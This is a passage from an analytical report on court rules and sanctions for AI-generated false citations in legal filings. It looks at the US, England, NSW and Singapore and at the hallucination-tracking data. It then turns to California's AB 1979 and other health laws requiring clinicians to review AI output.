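Florida's rule is the shortest. The state's Supreme Court adopted it on 28 May 2026 without first asking for comments, and it superseded local courts' orders on AI disclosure and certification. The court wanted a "statewide, uniform replacement" for those orders, according to EIN Presswire's *Supreme Court amends rules to address AI use in court filings* (2026). Anyone who signs a filing now represents that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". The rule applies to both lawyers and self-represented litigants, as Jones Day's *Supreme Court of Florida Creates Statewide Standard for Artificial Intelligence Certification*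 (2026) confirms. It does not require them to disclose that they used AI.

Most of the uncertainty is about the words "accurately cited", which Florida judges will have to interpret. On a narrow reading, they cover only the case's name, volume and page. A lawyer who cited a real case for something the court never decided would then not break this promise, although the duty of candour would still apply. A broader reading would also prohibit false quotations and misstated holdings.

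Texas has tried to separate fabricated authorities from disputed readings of real ones in the text of its rule. Under the Supreme Court of Texas' *Preliminary Approval of Amendments to Texas Rule of Civil Procedure 13* (2026), signers represent that they have checked the whole filing for accuracy and, in particular, that none of its citations, quotations or holdings are fabricated. The appellate version adds citations to the record. An official comment explains that the rule does not cover disputes over how to interpret or apply existing authorities, or how persuasive they are. Baker Botts' *Every Cite, Every Time* (2026) concludes that the rule would not cover whether an authority supports the proposition it is cited for. That seems right for a strained reading of a case. But a brief that attributes to a real case a holding found nowhere in the judgment has arguably fabricated that holding,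 so the rule may cover the worst misdescriptions.

The Texas promise is also firmer than Rule 11's in one respect, because signers promise without qualification that they have verified the filing's accuracy. They promise that it is not groundless only to the best of their knowledge after reasonable inquiry. The sanctions are milder to compensate. Judges must presume good faith and keep the sanction proportionate. Before resorting to contempt, striking or dismissal, they must either try a lesser sanction or explain in writing why it would not be enough. The court expected the amendments to take effect on 1 October 2026, but Baker Botts found no final order two months later. The court may still change the wording, so Texas lawyers cannot yet treat the amendments as law.

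### How the Tenth Circuit changed its rule

The Tenth Circuit published the first version of its requirement on 18 September 2026. It applied only to "any document prepared with the assistance of generative artificial intelligence". A person would have had to verify independently that the authorities existed, that the quotations, citations and legal analysis were accurate, and that the document complied with the relevant rules and ethical obligations.

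After a comment period, the court made two changes. It extended the rule to every brief, motion and paper, with a closing sentence that gives the certifications the same force whether or not the filer used AI. This puts many more filers under the rule. The court also dropped the proposal's requirement of accurate legal analysis. The adopted text, as Baker Botts describes it, instead requires that each authority support its proposition, which is more manageable for filers. Opposing lawyers disagree about legal analysis in almost every appeal, and a rule that made the losing side's analysis a false certification would have been unworkable. Lawyers can also dispute whether an authority supports a proposition, but a reviewer can settle the clear cases by reading the authority.

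Not all news reports reflect the change. *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* (Henderson, 2026) describes mandatory human review of filings that use AI. *In A First, 10th Circuit Addresses AI With New Rules* (Keckley, 2026) describes human review of all submissions, which matches the adopted text. A lawyer who relied on the first report might think that a brief written without AI needed no certified check.

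The rule requires a human to do the verification. A second chatbot would not count, but the person need not be the signer, so a partner can rely on an associate who has read the cases. If nobody has read them, the court may treat the affected issue as waived (given up by the party), strike the filing, dismiss the appeal or affirm the decision below. The National Law Review notes that waiver and striking were added to a list that already included monetary penalties. The court can sanction the signer, the represented party or both.

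Waiver is an unusual sanction because much of the harm falls on the client. The lawyer pays a fine, but a client whose lawyer invented a case to support a sound argument could lose the argument, and with it the appeal. This distinction does not apply to self-represented litigants, because the person who signs the filing is also the one who loses the issue. The National Law Review recommends that the court weigh the filer's conduct, with leniency for an isolated mistake that is promptly corrected and a stronger response to fabrication or repeated failures to check.

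None of the three rules lists the fourth check from the previous section, whether the authority is still good law. Rule 11 covers that check in federal trial courts through its reference to existing law. The three rules don't mention omitted precedents either. The Tenth Circuit's reference to ethical obligations probably covers some of these, because conduct rules already require lawyers to tell the court about binding decisions directly adverse to their client's position. That obligation does not extend to a helpful case the AI tool failed to find.

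### Federal rulemaking

The day after the Florida Supreme Court acted, Patricia Barksdale, a federal magistrate judge in Florida, sent an email suggesting that Rule 11 follow her state's example. Barksdale (2026), in *Rules Suggestion*, proposed adding a fifth item to the list of what a filer certifies, that "the legal authorities exist and are accurately cited". As with the other four, the filer would certify this only to the best of their knowledge after a reasonable inquiry. She hoped the change would prevent further standing orders from judges who see a gap in Rule 11. Two judges in her district had issued such orders within about two months, according to The National Law Review's *Federal Judge Proposes Rule 11 Amendment to Address Generative AI*. Moseley (2025), in *PROPOSED RULE*, had earlier made a much more drastic suggestion, asking for an expanded Rule 11 that would exclude AI.

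Such suggestions go first to the Advisory Committee on Civil Rules, which scheduled a meeting in Washington for 21 October 2026, according to Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Advisory Committee on Civil Rules meeting*. An amendment that the committee favours must still go through public comment, two more judicial bodies, the Supreme Court and a period in which Congress can block it. This usually takes two to three years. Federal filers will therefore work under the present text throughout 2027, whatever the committee decided about Barksdale's suggestion.

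The wider outlook for federal AI rules is poor. Overley (2026) reported on 3 November that the judiciary's efforts were bogged down in concerns about burdens on litigators, the slowness of rulemaking and the definition of AI, and that officials were "inching toward mothballing the prominent project". He may well have meant a separate project on evidence. A different advisory committee has drafted Rule 707, which would hold AI-generated evidence to the reliability standard for expert testimony, and Rule 901(c), on proving that evidence is authentic. Baker Botts reports that this committee declined in May 2026 to advance rules on AI-generated evidence. It then planned an October symposium on whether the drafts were necessary, according to Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. The difficulty of defining AI is a real obstacle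 for rules of that kind but does not affect Barksdale's proposal, which is eight words long and does not mention AI.

### England and Wales

The leading English decision is *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), which dealt with two cases where lawyers had relied on authorities that did not exist. Dame Victoria Sharp, one of the country's most senior judges, said that AI carries both risks and opportunities and that lawyers must use it with proper oversight. English lawyers already had a duty not to mislead the court or put forward points that are not properly arguable, and citing a fictitious case breaches it. The judgment lists what a court can do in response: admonish the lawyer publicly, order the lawyer to pay costs, strike out the case, refer the lawyer to a regulator or the police, or start contempt proceedings.

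Under October 2025 guidance for judges, lawyers who use AI responsibly ordinarily need not mention it, but judges may ask individual lawyers to confirm that they have independently verified research from a chatbot. The Fifth Circuit's position is similar in spirit.

In February 2026 the Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts of England and Wales, proposed keeping that approach for legal argument and adding new rules for evidence. Under its interim report, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents*, statements of case (which set out each side's claims) and skeleton arguments (written summaries of legal argument) would need no declaration about AI if they name the lawyer who takes professional responsibility for them. The council's working group feared that a declaration would prompt more questions for the court and cause delay. It also expected AI to become so common in legal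 software that nobody could easily say when a lawyer had used it.

For trial witness statements, by contrast, the lawyer would have to declare that nobody had used AI to generate the content, which includes "altering, embellishing, strengthening, diluting or rephrasing" the witness's evidence. English rules want testimony in the witness's own words as far as possible, and a chatbot asked to tidy a statement would replace those words with its own. Experts could use AI but would have to name the tools and explain how they used them, except for administrative uses such as transcription. The council cites a 2025 survey of 525 expert witnesses, 20% of whom had used AI in that role.

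American courts have mostly aimed their AI rules at briefs, which is nearly the reverse of the council's scheme. The council's scheme makes good sense because an opponent or a judge can look up a false citation, but they can't find out what a witness would have said without the software unless the lawyer recorded the interview. A declaration therefore gives the court information it could not otherwise get.

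The proposals are not yet law. In mid-November 2026, the Civil Justice Council's official project page, *Use of AI in preparing court documents*, still listed only the interim report. The project leaves out people without a lawyer. The council sees their use of AI as a harder problem because they have no professional regulator and AI may be the only help they can get.

### New South Wales and Singapore

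New South Wales, in Australia, already has firm rules of the kind the council proposes for witnesses. Under a practice note from its Chief Justice, affidavits and witness statements must state that nobody used AI to generate their content. In exceptional cases, a party can ask for permission to use AI to prepare an exhibit, but must give detailed information about the plan. Written submissions may draw on AI, but the author must then verify in the body of the document that the authorities exist, are accurate and are relevant to the case. Relevance is less demanding than the Tenth Circuit's requirement of support, because a relevant case can contradict the argument it is cited for.

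Singapore's courts allow filers to use AI in court documents and don't require a statement about it up front. The court may later ask a filer to declare that any AI use followed its guidance on accuracy. This spares filers paperwork unless the court has a reason to ask, but the court loses the chance to remind careless filers to check their work before they submit it.

### Should rules mention AI at all?

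Supporters of new rules argue that the old ones are too vague. Rule 11 requires a reasonable inquiry but doesn't list what to check, and self-represented litigants are unlikely to know the court decisions that filled in the details. The National Law Review argues that the Tenth Circuit's proposal gave filers specific checks to build into their work, although it acknowledges that the effect is unproven. This clarity is a good reason to list the checks, but it doesn't show that the rule has to mention AI. The court's final text keeps a list and applies it to everyone.

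A rule that specifically mentions AI can prompt people to check their filings, since someone who has to write "I used ChatGPT" above a signature may stop to wonder whether the cases are real. The Civil Justice Council also thinks a declaration from a litigant without a lawyer would at least alert the court to possible errors, though it accepts that some litigants would ignore the requirement. Yeary adds that opposing lawyers can use certificates to decide what to challenge, and can cite a false certificate when they ask for sanctions.

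The most common objection is duplication. Law Week Colorado calls AI-labelling mandates unnecessary because lawyers who fail to read what they sign already violate Rule 11, as the lawyers in *Mata* did. The National Law Review makes the same point about certificates of accuracy. Both are right about lawyers, but the objection applies equally to AI-neutral rules, so it doesn't count against AI-specific rules in particular. Florida's court accepted some overlap to remove doubt about its judges' power to impose sanctions.

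Defining AI is the more serious difficulty. The Tenth Circuit's first draft left it unclear whether a lawyer who used AI only to correct grammar had to certify anything. Judge Sharon Coleman in Illinois forbids the use of AI to "draft memoranda", but The National Law Review observes that a lawyer could still research with a chatbot, write the memorandum without AI and include fake cases from the chatbot. As word processors and legal databases gain more AI features, honest lawyers will find it harder to say whether they used AI.

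If the duty to check a filing applies with or without AI, a court can enforce it without establishing whether AI was used. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Possible $5K Sanctions for Repeated Mis-Citation in Coomer v. Lindell* (2026) reports that Judge Wang found a brief had attributed a Kansas trial court's decision to the Tenth Circuit. She had previously sanctioned the defence lawyers over AI-generated errors, but this time she did not need to find out whether AI was responsible, because the duty to check was the same "regardless of whether generative artificial intelligence was used or not".

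Critics also worry that AI-specific rules discourage useful work. A lawyer who must disclose AI use to a sceptical judge may avoid a tool that would have helped the client, or use it without telling the court. Judge Matthew Kacsmaryk's order in Texas, for example, describes legal briefing as an unsuitable use of AI platforms, partly because they can invent quotations and partly because they have sworn no oath to uphold the law. Nobody knows how much useful work such orders deter, because court files don't record a lawyer's decision not to use AI. The harm is probably greatest for people who cannot afford a lawyer, and the Civil Justice Council is reluctant to discourage them from using AI for that reason.

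AI-neutral rules have a clear advantage over AI-specific orders because they don't have to define AI and are less likely to discourage its use. Their weakness is that filers can certify the required checks without having read the list of them. In Florida and the Tenth Circuit, and in Texas if its rule becomes final, signing or filing a document counts as certification. In *Mata*, Peter LoDuca signed the response without checking its cases. Judge Wang requires a separate certificate, so signers at least see what they are certifying, and Judge Cronan requires them to describe what they did. A court could adopt a written certificate without asking about AI, by having every filer confirm who read the cited authorities and compared them with the brief.

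## Have court rules and sanctions reduced false citations?

Nobody knows whether court rules and sanctions have reduced false citations. The continued growth in known cases since Judge Castel penalised the lawyers in *Mata* does not prove that sanctions have failed, although commentators often take it as proof. The count covers only false citations that a court noticed and wrote about, so it can rise even while lawyers are becoming more careful.

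### What the Charlotin database records

Most published counts come from a database run by Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist. He lists decisions that discuss AI use more than in passing and in which the court found, or implied, that a party had relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation is not enough. He does include some decisions where nobody confirmed the AI use, and describes this as a judgement call. He doesn't try to track every false citation or every use of AI in court.

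On 10 October 2026 the database had 2,184 entries, 1,492 of them (68%) from the United States. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, downloaded the list two days later and counted 885 US entries involving self-represented litigants and 587 involving lawyers. The US entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, and had already reached 361 for 2026. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), a paper from the same month, gives a slightly higher worldwide total of 2,203, including 1,264 from 2026.

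Canada, Australia and Britain have the most entries after the United States. They had 173, 74 and 59 when the total was 1,600, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). Members of the public submit many of the cases, so the ranking partly reflects where Charlotin has contributors and where courts publish their decisions.

Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings Faster Than Courts* (2026) concludes that the problem is accelerating, because the database had 574 US cases for the first half of 2026 and 526 for all of 2025. That comparison doesn't show when the growth happened. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) recorded 149 entries worldwide on 9 June 2025 and 690 on 16 December. Together with the later totals, these counts show how fast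 the database grew.

| Period | Entries added | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June to 16 December 2025 | 541 | 2.8 |
| 16 December 2025 to 17 May 2026 | 765 | 5.0 |
| 17 May to 10 October 2026 | 729 | 5.0 |

False-citation cases accelerated in 2025, reaching five or six a day by December, according to Ochsner's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*. The rate has hardly changed since. This is no evidence of a decline, and the steady rate may partly reflect how many decisions Charlotin and his contributors have time to process. In a separate Canadian tracker, the number of decisions was still rising faster, with 8 in 2024, 104 in 2025 and 146 between January and late September 2026, according to Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026). Self-represented litigants accounted for 83% of the Canadian decisions, compared with 59% of the US entries in Charlotin's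 database.

Many courts only issue a warning, though news reports sometimes describe these entries as sanctions. Charlotin recorded a warning in 21 of 50 consecutive entries from January 2026 in an earlier copy of the database, and no outcome in nine. Vaquill found a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers, and a dollar amount in 158. The median amount was $3,000, and some of the amounts were the other side's legal fees. In Canada, 77% of the decisions recorded a warning or no sanction.

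### Why the count doesn't give the error rate

A false citation enters the database only if someone notices it, the court mentions it in a decision, and Charlotin or a contributor finds that decision. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions Noting Suspected AI* (2026) points out that errors are probably missed at every stage. In particular, most decisions come from state trial courts and never reach the legal databases where researchers could easily find them.

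The number of database entries in a year is roughly *N* × *q* × *s*, where *N* is the number of AI-assisted filings, *q* is the share of them with a false citation, and *s* is the share of those that reach the database. Only the product is known, and it can rise even if *q* falls. For example, if *N* is 100,000, *q* is 2% and *s* is 10%, the database gains 200 entries. If *N* triples the next year, *q* halves to 1% and *s* rises to 15%, it gains 450.

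Both *N* and *s* have probably risen since *Mata*. *Harboring No Hallucinations* (Rodriguez, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 54% of lawyers at private US firms were using generative AI for at least one purpose at work. Judges and their clerks now know what to look for, and software can check citations automatically. In *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, a federal court in Kansas warned a self-represented plaintiff without establishing whether the brief contained hallucinations. Charlotin's citation checker, PelAIkan, found at least two hallucinations in it.

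eDiscovery Today doubts that better detection explains the increase, because people would then also have found many more cases from 2023 and 2024. This objection is weaker than it looks. The database lists court decisions, and courts rarely go back through finished cases to check the citations. An invented case that nobody noticed in 2023 would therefore still be missing from the database, however good detection has become since.

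Improvements in AI tools could also reduce false citations. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) gave 92 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT models and found no consistent fall in the share of invented citations. GPT-5.1 invented significantly more than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. These results suggest that lawyers could not rely on a newer model to solve the problem. However, OpenAI has released newer models since, and the experiment did not measure how many invented citations lawyers remove before filing.

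Social Science Space's *a status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) notes that the 719 cases then in the database were a very small share of US litigation. This suggests that most briefs don't contain invented cases, but it doesn't give the error rate for filings that used AI, because most of that litigation may not have involved AI. Oliver Roberts has proposed requiring US courts to report AI-related sanctions to the office that administers the federal judiciary, according to Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026). This would produce a more complete count of sanctions, but it would still miss errors that nobody noticed.

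### Which lawyers get caught

Riana Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, used Charlotin's data to study the lawyers involved. She read the orders in 114 US cases decided between June 2023 and early October 2025 and looked up the size of each lawyer's firm. Half of the 129 firms and government offices were solo practices, and another 39.5% were firms with 2 to 25 lawyers. Only two had more than 1,000. The lawyers represented plaintiffs in 56% of the cases and defendants in 31%. Only 34 orders identified the AI tool; 18 of these mentioned ChatGPT, and six mentioned tools from Westlaw, a major legal research service.

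These figures don't show that a brief from a small firm is more likely to contain an invented case. Pfefferkorn describes the American legal profession as dominated by small and solo practices, so they would make up much of the list even if every firm had the same error rate. Small firms may also have a higher rate. She points to their heavy caseloads and lack of support staff, and a lawyer working alone has no colleague to read the draft. Comparing the rates would require knowing how many AI-assisted briefs firms of each size file.

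Her data contain some evidence on whether getting caught changes behaviour. Five lawyers appeared in more than one case, and one of them appeared in four within 30 days. That lawyer may have written some of the briefs before the first court objected, so they don't prove that the lawyer ignored a sanction. The New York appeal *LeTennier* provides clearer evidence. *Beyond the Mirage*, a New York State Bar Association article, reports that the papers contained 23 fake citations and that the lawyer had cited many of the fake cases after learning of the problem. He told the court that 90% of his citations were accurate. The court imposed a $5,000 sanction for the hallucinations.

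### The comparison nobody has made

No published study appears to have compared false citations in courts with and without AI rules, or in the same court before and after it adopted one. Sorting Charlotin's database by court would not settle the question, because a new rule may lead judges to check filings more closely. The database could then gain entries even if filers were making fewer errors.

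A useful study would take a random sample of filings, whether or not anyone had complained about them, and look up every citation. Florida's rule took effect on 15 June 2026, so researchers could compare filings there before and after that date, and do the same in a state that had not changed its rules. The second state would show how much the error rate had changed for other reasons, such as better AI tools or publicity about sanctions.

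Researchers could also compare federal judges who have standing orders on AI with judges in the same district who do not. Many districts assign cases largely at random, so the lawyers and cases should be similar on average, and a difference in error rates would probably come from the orders. The comparison might still underestimate their effect, because lawyers who start checking citations for one judge may do it for the others too.

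Researchers would need large samples to detect an effect. If 2% of filings not covered by a rule cited a nonexistent case, compared with 1% of filings covered by one, they would need about 2,300 filings from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Software could do the initial check for nonexistent cases, and *Who Checks the Citations?* provides a collection of citations for testing such software, with categories of error drawn from real filings. Checking whether real cases support the points they are cited for would take far more human work.

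### Three filings and where the checks failed

Some individual cases show where checking broke down, although they can't show how well the rules work overall. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a federal case in New York, the defendant's lawyer used three rounds of AI review, but 14 of the 60 cases he cited did not exist. If each round had independently caught half of the invented cases, the first draft would have contained about 112 of them, almost twice the total number of cases he cited. The reviews must have caught few of the errors or kept missing the same ones. A person could have found all 14 by looking up the case names in a legal database.

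The lawyer also answered the court's requests for corrections with more false citations. In February 2026 the judge entered a default judgment, so the client lost without a decision on the merits. The court awarded fees in October.

A lack of instructions is a less convincing explanation for the Illinois case. In December 2025, a court there sanctioned a law firm whose AI policy already required meticulous review, much as a court rule would have. Such a policy can fail because the partner who signs a brief sees only the finished document, where checked and unchecked citations look the same. To find out whether anyone followed the policy, the partner has to ask who opened each case or look some of them up.

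In Louisiana, a lawyer used the chatbot Claude to write a motion to exclude evidence in a personal injury case, and his law clerk found fabricated quotations in the first draft. The Straits Times reports that the lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reviewing it. Judge Jerry Edwards Jr. then found seven quotations that were missing from the cited decisions or misrepresented them. The clerk had checked only the first draft. The lawyer should have taken the correct words from the judgments himself, or at least had the clerk check the new version.

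Edwards fined him $1,000 in May 2026 and sent him on a three-hour course, writing that "Ignorance of the risks of AI usage is no longer an excuse". Edwards still granted part of the motion. Charlotin told the news agency AFP that lawyers sometimes win despite hallucinations because they are right on the merits. This is fair to the client, but it also means that lawyers can cite an invented authority without losing the argument.

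### Errors in judges' own orders

In July 2025, two federal judges withdrew orders containing AI errors. One of them, Julien Neals in New Jersey, withdrew an opinion in a securities case against the drug company CorMedix after a lawyer pointed out false quotations. He later told Senator Charles Grassley that an intern had used ChatGPT.

The other order came from a federal judge in Mississippi and temporarily blocked a state law restricting the teaching of diversity, equity and inclusion in public schools. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) lists the order's errors as a nonexistent appeal decision, misidentified parties, invented extracts from the legislation and declarations by fictitious people. The court acknowledged that a law clerk had used generative AI and said that the draft should never have gone on the docket. It called the errors clerical and said they had not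 affected its core reasoning. The Fifth Circuit disagreed, and in October 2026 it vacated the preliminary injunction that had followed the order and sent the case to a different judge, because an observer might question whether the proceedings had been impartial.

Dechert also describes a state judge in Oklahoma who admitted using ChatGPT for research and issuing an order with two citations to nonexistent cases. Rule 11 does not cover any of these judges because it applies to people who present papers to a court. Judges have legal training, staff and good databases, and no client pressing them to cut costs, yet their offices have still issued orders citing invented authorities. This suggests that careless lawyers in small firms are not the whole problem.

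False authorities in a published decision can also spread. Castel attached the text of *Varghese* to his *Mata* opinion as a warning, and according to UNC Law Library, both Westlaw and its main competitor, Lexis, initially imported the fake judgment with working links. They removed it within days and now put warnings on decisions that discuss such cases. UNC Law Library found that by June 2026 only one other court had cited *Varghese*, to explain the danger. Database editors can add warnings when a judge identifies a case as fake, but they have no such signal when a judge relies on a fake case believing it is real.

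### Would certificates or heavier sanctions deter anyone?

A certification rule adds very little incentive for a lawyer who weighs the likely fine against the effort of checking. A lawyer who files an invented case already risks a sanction under Rule 11, and signing another statement doesn't make the error easier to notice. Falsely certifying that they checked might make the sanction harsher, but that won't much worry a lawyer who expects nobody to notice the case.

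Rodriguez, who teaches legal writing at Brooklyn Law School, wants to strengthen Rule 11 itself. He argues that courts have applied it inconsistently and that the sanctions have failed to deter lawyers, who can save money by skipping the checks. In the cases he collected, individual fines ranged from $250 to $7,500. He proposes four changes:

- clarify what counts as a reasonable inquiry when a lawyer uses generative AI;
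- stop requiring proof of subjective bad faith when a judge raises the violation without a request from the other side;
- remove the "safe harbour" for hallucinations, which gives a lawyer 21 days to withdraw a challenged document before the other side can ask for sanctions;
- give judges more freedom to compensate people harmed by fake authorities.

The change to the safe harbour would affect incentives most directly. If an opponent discovers an invented case and threatens a Rule 11 motion, the lawyer can avoid it by withdrawing the document. This lowers the risk of filing first and checking only if someone complains. But the safe harbour also rewards prompt correction, which saves the court and the opponent time. Without it, some lawyers might defend fake cases for longer. Courts already use leniency to encourage honesty. In *Fletcher*, the Fifth Circuit said the lawyer would probably have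 received a lighter sanction if she had accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming.

Larger fines also work only if lawyers weigh the risk. Pfefferkorn found that in many of her cases the lawyer had not understood that AI tools could produce inaccurate results. A $50,000 fine would not deter such a lawyer any more than a $5,000 one, unless news of it taught him about the risk. The best argument for a specific instruction is that it can reach people who don't weigh the risk. Someone who must confirm that each quotation appears in the judgment has a task to complete before filing, even if the legal duty is unchanged. Raymond Brescia, a law professor whom Rodriguez discusses, similarly argues that disclosure rules complement sanctions because they apply before the harm is done.

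This argument is plausible, but the cases only partly support it. The Illinois firm already had an instruction and the *Flycatcher* lawyer already had a routine, so an instruction to "review" AI output would not have helped either of them much. The Tenth Circuit's demand for human verification would at least have ruled out checking only with AI. Pfefferkorn thinks declarations and compulsory training in every court might eventually reduce the number of sanctioned lawyers, but she expects some would still sign a declaration and then file invented cases.

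Courts can also limit certification requirements to the lawyers most likely to need them. According to Vaquill, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, sanctioned two lawyers in *Lnu v. Blanche* in June 2026. It fined them $2,500 each, suspended them from practising before it for six months, and imposed a certification requirement on their firm for two years. This approach spares other lawyers the paperwork, but it comes too late to help the client whose case led to the sanctions.

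Lawyer Ex Machina summarises a more demanding proposal by Shay Elbaum, which would require all filers to attach copies of any unpublished cases they cite. A lawyer can sign a certificate without opening a database, but has to find a copy of a case to attach it. The requirement would not stop everyone, since the *Mata* lawyers eventually gave the court supposed copies of their cases that ChatGPT had also generated. But those copies allowed Castel to examine the reasoning in *Varghese*, which he found flawed.

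## What do health laws require clinicians to review?

Legislators can't write as simple a test for a diagnosis as courts can for a citation, so most health laws on AI specify who must take part in a decision and leave the method of checking to the profession. These laws impose three different duties, although people call nearly all of the arrangements human review.

A *checking duty* requires a clinician to examine an AI output before anyone relies on it. A *decision duty* reserves a particular decision for a clinician. An *independence duty* usually falls on a hospital or clinic, which must ensure that its clinicians can disagree with the software.

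Suppose a program recommends sending home a patient with chest pain, and the doctor agrees after a glance at the screen. If the law required her to check the recommendation properly, she has broken that duty. If it required only that she make the decision, she has fulfilled it. If it required the hospital to let her decide independently, the hospital has fulfilled its duty as long as she had the time, information and authority to refuse, even though she didn't use them.

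| Law | Kind of duty | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Texas SB 1188 | Checking | Practitioners who use AI for diagnosis review the records it creates |
| Illinois HB 1806 | Checking and decision | Therapists approve AI-written treatment plans and make the therapeutic decisions |
| California AB 3030 | Optional checking | AI messages about a patient's health carry a disclaimer unless a clinician has reviewed them |
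| California SB 1120, Washington SB 5395, Georgia SB 444 | Decision | Clinicians make insurers' denials on medical grounds |
| California AB 1979 | Independence and decision | Providers preserve clinicians' judgement and don't let AI perform licensed functions alone |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Independence | Developers make human oversight possible and hospitals assign competent people to it |

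### California's AB 1979

Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1979 on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that a licensed provider "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment" whenever clinical decision support informs a patient's care, according to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026). The act doesn't list any reasonable steps, but they might include showing a doctor the data behind a recommendation and letting her reject it without a manager's approval.

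The act defines clinical decision support broadly, as an AI system whose prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis helps with decisions about diagnosis, treatment or the timing of care. An alarm that predicts sepsis and a chatbot that suggests diagnoses to a doctor would both qualify. Software for booking appointments, educating patients or processing payments does not qualify, as long as it does nothing on its own that requires a professional licence.

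AB 1979 also bars providers from using AI to "independently perform" a clinical function that the law reserves for licensed professionals. *加州新法 禁AI獨立執行醫療任務 須確保由專業人員判斷決策*, an article in the Chinese-language newspaper World Journal, gives prescribing drugs and ordering tests as examples. Providers also may not use AI to direct unlicensed staff in such work. For instance, a hospital could not have a program talk an unlicensed assistant through an assessment that only a nurse may carry out. Trainees working towards a licence may use AI tools in a supervised course.

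Ambient scribes are harder to classify under the act. It exempts automated systems for documentation and communication that don't involve professional judgement, and Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026) lists reminders and notices of updated records among the permitted uses. A scribe that only transcribes speech would probably be exempt too. But most scribes also select what is clinically relevant, and some have added a diagnosis nobody mentioned. Even if the vendor labels the product differently, a draft that proposes a diagnosis looks much like clinical decision support.

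### The stricter clauses that lawmakers deleted

An early version of AB 1979, dated 19 March 2026, prohibited AI "for any activity requiring the use of professional judgment", including assessing patients, explaining their care to families and handing patients over to another professional, according to the California Assembly Committee on Health's *AB 1979* (2026). On 9 April the bill's author, Assembly member Mia Bonta, narrowed the ban to AI that replaces professional judgement.

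Two weeks later she replaced the ban with two requirements. According to the California Assembly's *Assembly Third Reading* (2026), a provider had to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on the output of decision support, and that a licensed professional "exercises independent professional judgment when reviewing and approving" a decision based on that output. The second requirement was close to a duty to check, since it was written on the assumption that someone would review the decision and required that person to think about it.

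Lawmakers weakened both over the summer. The bill versions in CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026) show that in June they changed "exercises" to "retains the ability to exercise". On 2 July they deleted the ban on decisions based solely on AI, removed the reference to reviewing and approving, and added "reasonable steps". *Bill Analysis* (2026), by the California Board of Behavioral Sciences, which regulates the state's therapists, calls the changes since May "moderately significant".

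That description seems to understate the change of verb. The April text required a hospital to ensure that its clinicians used their judgement, while the final text only requires it to ensure that they are able to use it. A hospital can therefore comply even if its doctors accept every recommendation for a year, as long as they could have refused. Losing the ban on decisions based solely on AI probably matters less, because a doctor who glanced at the patient's chart before clicking "accept" could have claimed that the decision was also based on the chart.

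Some summaries still describe the stricter duty. The law firm Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) reports that providers must ensure a licensed clinician "exercises" independent judgement, under a heading about the clinician making the final call. AB 1979 prohibits AI from performing licensed functions alone, but it does not explicitly require a clinician to examine or approve each recommendation.

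The penalties also changed. Under the March version, a violation also counted as unfair competition, and hospitals that broke the rules wilfully or repeatedly faced misdemeanour charges. The July version still listed penalties for hospitals and clinics. Under the final text, the state's two medical boards have jurisdiction over violations by physicians, and licensing boards can seek an injunction when a violation amounts to practising without a licence. The text preserves remedies available under other laws but doesn't name a penalty for hospitals, even though they have the main duty. A prosecutor might still use California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful business practices generally.

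### What AB 1979 leaves out about time and workload

AB 1979 sets no minimum time for a review and no limit on how many recommendations a clinician may handle in an hour. It also doesn't mention batch approval, in which a clinician accepts many outputs with one action.

If a program proposes 60 prescription renewals and a doctor approves them all in five minutes, or five seconds each, the clinic could argue that the doctor did the prescribing and the program only prepared it. A regulator could reply that the program chose every drug and dose and the doctor's click was a formality, so the AI in effect acted independently. The act doesn't define "independently". The regulator would have a better argument under the independence duty, because a doctor with five seconds per patient has little real ability to disagree. No court has yet had to decide the question.

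The law can reasonably leave out a fixed review time. Renewing a stable patient's blood pressure tablets may take seconds, while a new cancer drug may take half an hour of reading, so any single minimum would be too long for one or too short for the other. The legislature could instead have required hospitals to record how long clinicians spend on reviews and how often they reject a recommendation. Those records would have given regulators some evidence of whether clinicians can disagree in practice.

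Doctors still owe patients ordinary care, which the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) describes as the skill and care that reasonably careful physicians would use in similar circumstances, with or without AI. A doctor who approves a dangerous prescription without reading it could fall short of this standard. But the standard depends partly on what other doctors do, so batch approval may become harder to call careless if it becomes common.

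The evidence that Bonta cited for the bill also raises a problem for the final text. She pointed to a 2023 experiment in which clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell from 73% to 62% when a systematically biased model advised them, and concluded that having a person involved is "not a panacea". Those clinicians were already free to reject the model's advice, so a law protecting that freedom would not have prevented the drop. Such a law would do more good where a hospital's procedures, rather than clinicians' trust in the software, stop them from rejecting its advice.

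### How nurses, doctors and hospitals differed

The California Nurses Association, which sponsored AB 1979, objected to letting AI make the substantive decision while a clinician supervises or signs off. The union wanted a "human in command" standard, under which the clinician makes the decision. It argued that when the law requires a licensed person to do something, an AI tool should not do it instead.

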